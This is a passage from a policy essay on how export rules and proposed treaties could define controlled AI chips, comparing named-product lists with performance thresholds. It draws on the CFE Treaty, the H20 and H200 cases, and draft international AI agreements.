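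The formula had little to do with this, since the H200 was below the limits throughout. The pace of sales depended on Nvidia and on officials in Washington and Beijing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

### A bill with a date instead of a list

The main chip bill of 2026 names no products. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which senators from both parties introduced in April, would give Congress 30 days' notice before the Bureau could approve sales to China and several other countries. It covers chips in three ways:

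- They come under 3A090 or the related entries for computers.
- They are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to such chips.
- They reach listed thresholds, including the 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700 that Intel reportedly gave its customers.

Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) summarized an earlier House version as covering chips at least as capable as the H20. The H20 is a poor guide to these thresholds, because they would also cover a chip with half its memory bandwidth and far less processing power.

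The bill would ban outright the sale of any data-centre chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a performance density of 21 or more if its TPP is at least 1,600. The H200 falls just outside these limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a performance density of 19.4. The bill would also ban the sale of any data-centre chip "first marketed for sale after January 1, 2026" that meets the much lower thresholds in 3A090.

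The date has the same effect as a list of existing types. The H200 is still eligible for a licence because it was already on sale, but an identical chip from a new company would not be. Khawam points out that this stops companies from designing new chips to fit just under the higher limits, as Nvidia did with the H20 under the old limits.

The bill doesn't define a new chip, which leaves room for disputes. Suppose Nvidia sold an H200 in 2027 with the same processor and more memory. Nvidia could call it a version of a chip that it first marketed in 2024, and the Bureau could call it a new product. The CFE negotiators also left "type" and "version" undefined, but they included a rule, which the bill lacks, that every version of a listed tank counted.

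The bill's thresholds would also be slow to change. The Bureau could not adjust them until two years after the government sends Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. A committee of government agencies would then have to approve the change by majority vote, which is still easier than getting 30 countries to agree. Forkast reported in mid-2026 that a Senate committee had added the bill to its annual defence bill. It had not become law by early December.

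### How well names work

Governments can restrict a chip quickly by naming it. US officials restricted the H20 with a letter, but took about eleven months to revise the formula that had let the A800 through. Governments can also restrict a chip by name without publishing a rule. According to CNAS, Chinese customs reportedly told agents in January 2026 that H200s could not enter the country, and officials could later relax that instruction without repealing anything.

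Names are also easier to check at a border. An officer can read "H200" on a label but would have to look up the chip's TPP of 15,832, so even under a formula, the practical way to inspect a shipment is to start from the name. The October 2023 thresholds covered Nvidia's A100, A800, H100, H800, L4, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, among others, and a freight company can check shipments against that list without calculating anything.

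Smugglers can disguise a listed chip by changing its label. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling ring that had replaced the Nvidia labels on H100s and H200s with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". A performance formula would not have caught those shipments either, unless somebody had tested the chips. But a manufacturer that renamed its own product would be acting legally under a rule that lists only names.

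Manufacturers also choose chip names for marketing. Nvidia has sold the H100 as a plug-in card with a TPP of about 12,100 and as a server module with a TPP of 15,832. A rule that named the H100 would have to treat the two alike or specify which one it covered. The CFE drafters had the same trouble with the YPR-765, but armies keep a vehicle's name for decades, while Nvidia releases new chips every year or two.

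Listing chips by name works least well for chips that nobody sells. Large cloud companies design chips for their own data centres, and these may have only an internal code name and no public data sheet. Officials could not list such a chip until they had heard of it, although its maker would know its TPP from the start.

A list of chip names is also of little use at the factory. According to CNAS, Huawei got nearly three million TSMC dies for the Ascend 910B, probably through a TSMC customer called Sophgo. TSMC could have checked the order against a list that included the Ascend 910B and still filled it, because the customer was Sophgo and the dies did not yet carry Huawei's name.

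## What a formula paired with a list would look like for AI chips

States that wanted to limit AI chips by treaty would first have to agree on what to count, as the CFE negotiators did with tanks. Researchers have drafted or outlined several such agreements since 2025. Most define a chip by its speed or purpose and name products only as examples.

### How published proposals define a covered chip

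*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, and the other four deal mainly with verification and leave the threshold open.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans very large training runs. It defines AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", along with other hardware that could be effectively repurposed, and leaves the precise wording to an annex. It acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, so it relies on a threshold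 for groups of chips. States would have to keep any cluster above 16 *H100-equivalents* in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it.

The draft defines one H100-equivalent as the speed of one Nvidia H100, which it gives as a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824, but Nvidia's data sheet implies 15,832. Sixteen H100s, which fill two standard servers, are therefore within the limit if an inspector counts the chips by name, but over it if the inspector adds up their TPP from the data sheet. The difference is only 0.05%, and a sensible inspector would ignore it, but the draft's definitions include no rule for which measure to use.

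A cluster also comes under the rule if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This matters most for the H20, the slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China, because it has a lot of memory for its speed. An owner could keep 106 H20s together without declaring them if the rule counted only TPP, but the memory test lowers the limit to 13. Another version of the definitions, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no memory test and would allow 107.

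Other proposals set different thresholds. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023; Koopmanschap and Barten cite the 2025 version) would require a licence for systems that perform more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, the combined speed of about 1,000 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, another plan they compare, sets its licensing threshold at a tenth of that.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, defines an AI chip by function, as one that "efficiently executes" the computations AI needs, and gives the H100 as its example. People would argue over "efficiently" in the same way they argued over "primarily" in the definition of a tank.

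*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues, comes closest to the CFE method. It proposes an international body that would set thresholds for speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed, keep control lists of chip types, and update them regularly. It also suggests defining a high-performance chip by its results on MLPerf, a set of standard AI tests. These tests would measure what a chip achieves in practice, but the results also depend on the software.

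Aarne and Petrie (2025) argue in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still workable. They cite the American formula of October 2023, after which they say smuggling replaced legal circumvention. This slightly overstates the formula's success, since Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just below the new thresholds.

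Even the unit of measurement can change. According to Fudan University, a US draft rule that officials withdrew in 2026 reportedly measured purchases in GB300s, a newer Nvidia product, instead of H100s. A unit named after a product goes out of date when the product does, though converting to a new unit takes only arithmetic.

### An entry for Hopper

Hopper is Nvidia's name for the design behind the H100, H200, H800 and H20. The entry below is the author's illustration, modelled on the *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, and no government has proposed it.

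| Part of the entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Type | Hopper: any product built on Nvidia's GH100 die |
| Exemplar | H100 server module, 80 GB |
| Type rule | Every model and version of Hopper counts at the exemplar's TPP of 15,832, unless the list of reduced versions gives a lower figure |
| Versions at signature | H100, H200, H800, GH200 |
| Reduced versions | H20, at a TPP of 2,368, subject to the footnote |
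| Data for each version | TPP, die area, memory size, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth |
| Footnote | A version counts as reduced only if its maker has disabled the missing circuits permanently and inspectors have confirmed this on a sample |

The H100 is the obvious exemplar because it is the best-known chip in its family and several proposals already measure other chips against it. An exemplar represents the other versions, so it doesn't have to be the best one.

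The CFE negotiators never defined "type". This entry defines it by the die because Nvidia's family names are too broad. The Blackwell family, for example, includes both the B300 and ordinary gaming cards. But data-centre and gaming cards can also share a die, as Nvidia's L40 and RTX 4090 do, so an entry for that die would need a list of exempt gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement could probably exempt consumer cards, as long as someone checked that nobody was stockpiling them.

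The type rule covers the H200, but a performance formula would cover it too, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100.

The type rule makes more difference for the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the processors in the A800 and H800 as basically identical to those in the A100 and H100. Both fell outside the American formula for about eleven months, but a type rule would have covered them from the day they went on sale. Covering such chips immediately is the best reason to add names to a formula, ahead of saving inspectors some arithmetic.

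The H20 resembles a CFE look-alike in that it reportedly has the same die as the H100, it looks much the same from outside, and its maker has reduced what it can do. But a look-alike could not carry an infantry squad, so an army gained no infantry carriers by buying more of them. An H20 does the same work as an H100, mostly more slowly, though it can be faster when generating text for a single user. Seven H20s have a higher combined TPP than one H100.

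Exempting the H20 completely would therefore be a mistake. The entry instead counts it at its own TPP, which is about 15 per cent of an H100's. The CFE Treaty had no such weighting, so a T-34 from the Second World War counted as much towards the ceiling as a Leopard 2. If an agreement limited running AI models as well as training them, 15 per cent would be too low, and the weighting would have to include memory bandwidth.

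### What would replace the welds

The H20 would need some equivalent of the MT-LB's welds, to show that nobody could easily undo the reduction. A chipmaker can reduce a chip in at least three ways:

- a limit in the *firmware*, the software stored in the device itself,
- *fuses*, tiny links inside the chip that the factory burns out to switch off circuits, or
- a new, smaller die that never had the circuits.

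A firmware limit is the weakest evidence, because someone can remove it without leaving a mark. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an Intel service that switches on extra features in server processors after delivery. In 2010 owners of AMD's Radeon HD 6950 graphics card found that different firmware could switch on its disabled processing units and turn it into the more expensive HD 6970. In 2021 Nvidia released a driver that accidentally lifted the restriction on cryptocurrency mining from its RTX 3060 cards.

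Fuses are the closest equivalent of the welds, because a burnt-out link inside a finished chip is almost impossible to restore. But a blown fuse proves that a chip is permanently limited only if the fuse controls the circuit directly and no firmware can override it. Inspectors could confirm that only from the design files. Nvidia does not appear to have published how it slows the H20.

A smaller die without the disabled circuits would make the reduction permanent, but it costs a lot to design, and the American formula discourages it. Disabled circuits count towards the die area and so lower a chip's performance density, which gives Nvidia a reason to leave them on the chip, where someone might one day switch them on again. To make reductions permanent, a treaty would have to drop the density test or exclude disabled circuits from the die area.

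Inspectors would also have to check the chips themselves, because a speed test shows only how fast a chip runs with its current firmware. For new chips with built-in monitoring hardware, Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand, including detailed imaging to confirm that each sampled chip matches its design. If a maker hid 1,000 altered chips in its output, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 altered chips, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent.

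Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the standard should be for hardware to show signs of tampering, because no hardware can resist a determined state forever. The MT-LB's welds met that standard, and fuses in a chip could too. A firmware limit could meet it only if the chip produced a signed record of the firmware it was running and inspectors trusted the signature.

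### What carries over from tanks

A list of names should let inspectors tell whether a known chip is covered at least as quickly as it did for tanks. A chip can hold a secret key and use it to sign messages, as *Keep the Future Human* points out, so an inspector could check its identity electronically. Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to register its large clusters by location, chip type, quantity and, where available, serial number. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year.

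The list would also be short. Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre products from the mid-2000s to 2025, and none of those released before 2019 reached the American thresholds. The CFE Protocol had more than 240 entries for treaty-limited weapons alone. Chips from AMD, Google, Huawei and others would lengthen a chip list, but probably not to 240 entries.

The definition would cover new chips until someone listed them, as the CFE Treaty's definition did for France's Leclerc tank. This would work well for chips on the open market, because makers publish the speeds of chips they want to sell. It would work less well for chips that a cloud company designs for its own use, because a state could keep their specifications from the other parties.

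Parties could also update a chip list without ratification. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body proposes changes to the definitions, which need no parliamentary approval, but the United States and China could each veto a change. The CFE parties did not need ratification to update their lists either, and they still had not done so by 1996, so ratification is only one cause of delay.

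### What does not carry over

Chips change much faster than tanks. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. The CFE parties took five and a half years to acknowledge that their lists were out of date, long enough for chips to become about 14 times faster at Nvidia's pace. Products also come and go quickly. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) puts combined sales of the H100 and H200 at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

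Old entries would stay useful for longer than those sales figures suggest. IFP also reports that the typical price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, so customers still wanted the chips already installed. A list two years out of date would still cover much of the hardware in use, but not the most powerful chips.

There are also far more AI chips than there were weapons. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, about a hundred times the number of weapons that the CFE states declared at signature. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of the chips to an owning company. The list would not be longer as a result, because its length depends on the number of types, but inspectors could not count the chips one by one.

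Photographs would be nearly useless, because chips with very different abilities can look the same. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell what a chip does from the outside. A useful exchange of information about chips would include images of their circuits, which Nvidia and Huawei both regard as trade secrets.

Chips also matter mainly in groups. An undeclared tank adds one tank to an army, but someone with a few thousand undeclared chips can connect them and train a model. A list identifies each chip, but not where it is or what it is connected to. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container.

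The most important difference is that a definition of AI chips based on performance goes out of date. A 16.5-tonne tank from 1990 still counted as a tank in 2020. If Nvidia's chips keep doubling in speed every 1.43 years from the H100's launch in 2022, a single chip will be as fast as 16 H100s by about 2028. The threshold that Scher and colleagues wrote for clusters would then apply to individual chips. *Keep the Future Human* warns of the same effect.

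Better algorithms, by contrast, let developers reach a given ability with less computing, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a safety threshold would have to fall over time. Companies would therefore want the parties to raise the number while safety officials would want them to lower it, and a body that decides by consensus could easily leave it unchanged.

Export rules do not have this problem, because one government can change them. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China came only weeks after President Trump announced the change. A treaty could not be changed that quickly, but it could bind China's own chipmakers, which American export rules reach only indirectly.

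### Keeping the list and the threshold current

Parties could list a new chip provisionally on the day a state gives notice of it and keep it listed until they all agree to remove it. Scher and colleagues propose a weaker version for some other changes. The head of their proposed technical body could change the training limits or the cluster size immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Provisional listing would have no such time limit, which would make it much stronger but also make mistakes hard to undo. If states could give notice of one another's chips, they might also use the procedure to burden a competitor's product.

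A less strict rule would list a chip automatically unless a party objected within, say, 60 days. This would suit routine cases, and governments could examine every new chip because at most a few dozen launch each year. It would do little for disputed chips, because parties could object so easily. Requiring them to support each objection with test results would help. As with the CFE look-alikes, neither rule should apply to the list of reduced versions, where a new entry lowers a state's count.

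A technical panel could handle questions of fact, such as whether a fuse really disables a circuit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a working group define what counts as a high-performance chip. Its members would come from technical agencies such as America's standards institute, trade bodies such as the European Commission's trade department, and the governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. This group might agree quickly, partly because it does not include China. A panel with Chinese members would be more useful but slower, and companies would hesitate to show it their designs. That panel also could not decide where to set the threshold. Aarne and Petrie expect states to keep renegotiating the threshold, since nothing in the hardware would stop a country that makes its own chips from ignoring a limit it no longer accepted.

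The parties could set a date for reviewing the threshold. Ansari points to the European Union's AI Act, which applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months. The Act allows updates but has no formula for making them automatically. A review date is not enough, though, since the CFE update was still unfinished at three review conferences in a row.

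A better approach would be to write future thresholds into the treaty, each taking effect on a fixed date unless all the parties agreed to stop it. The American limit on transistor counts for chip factories already rises this way. The drawback is that the drafters have to guess how fast chips will improve. If they expected speeds to double every two years, they would plan for chips to be eight times faster after six years, but at the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, they would be 18 times faster.
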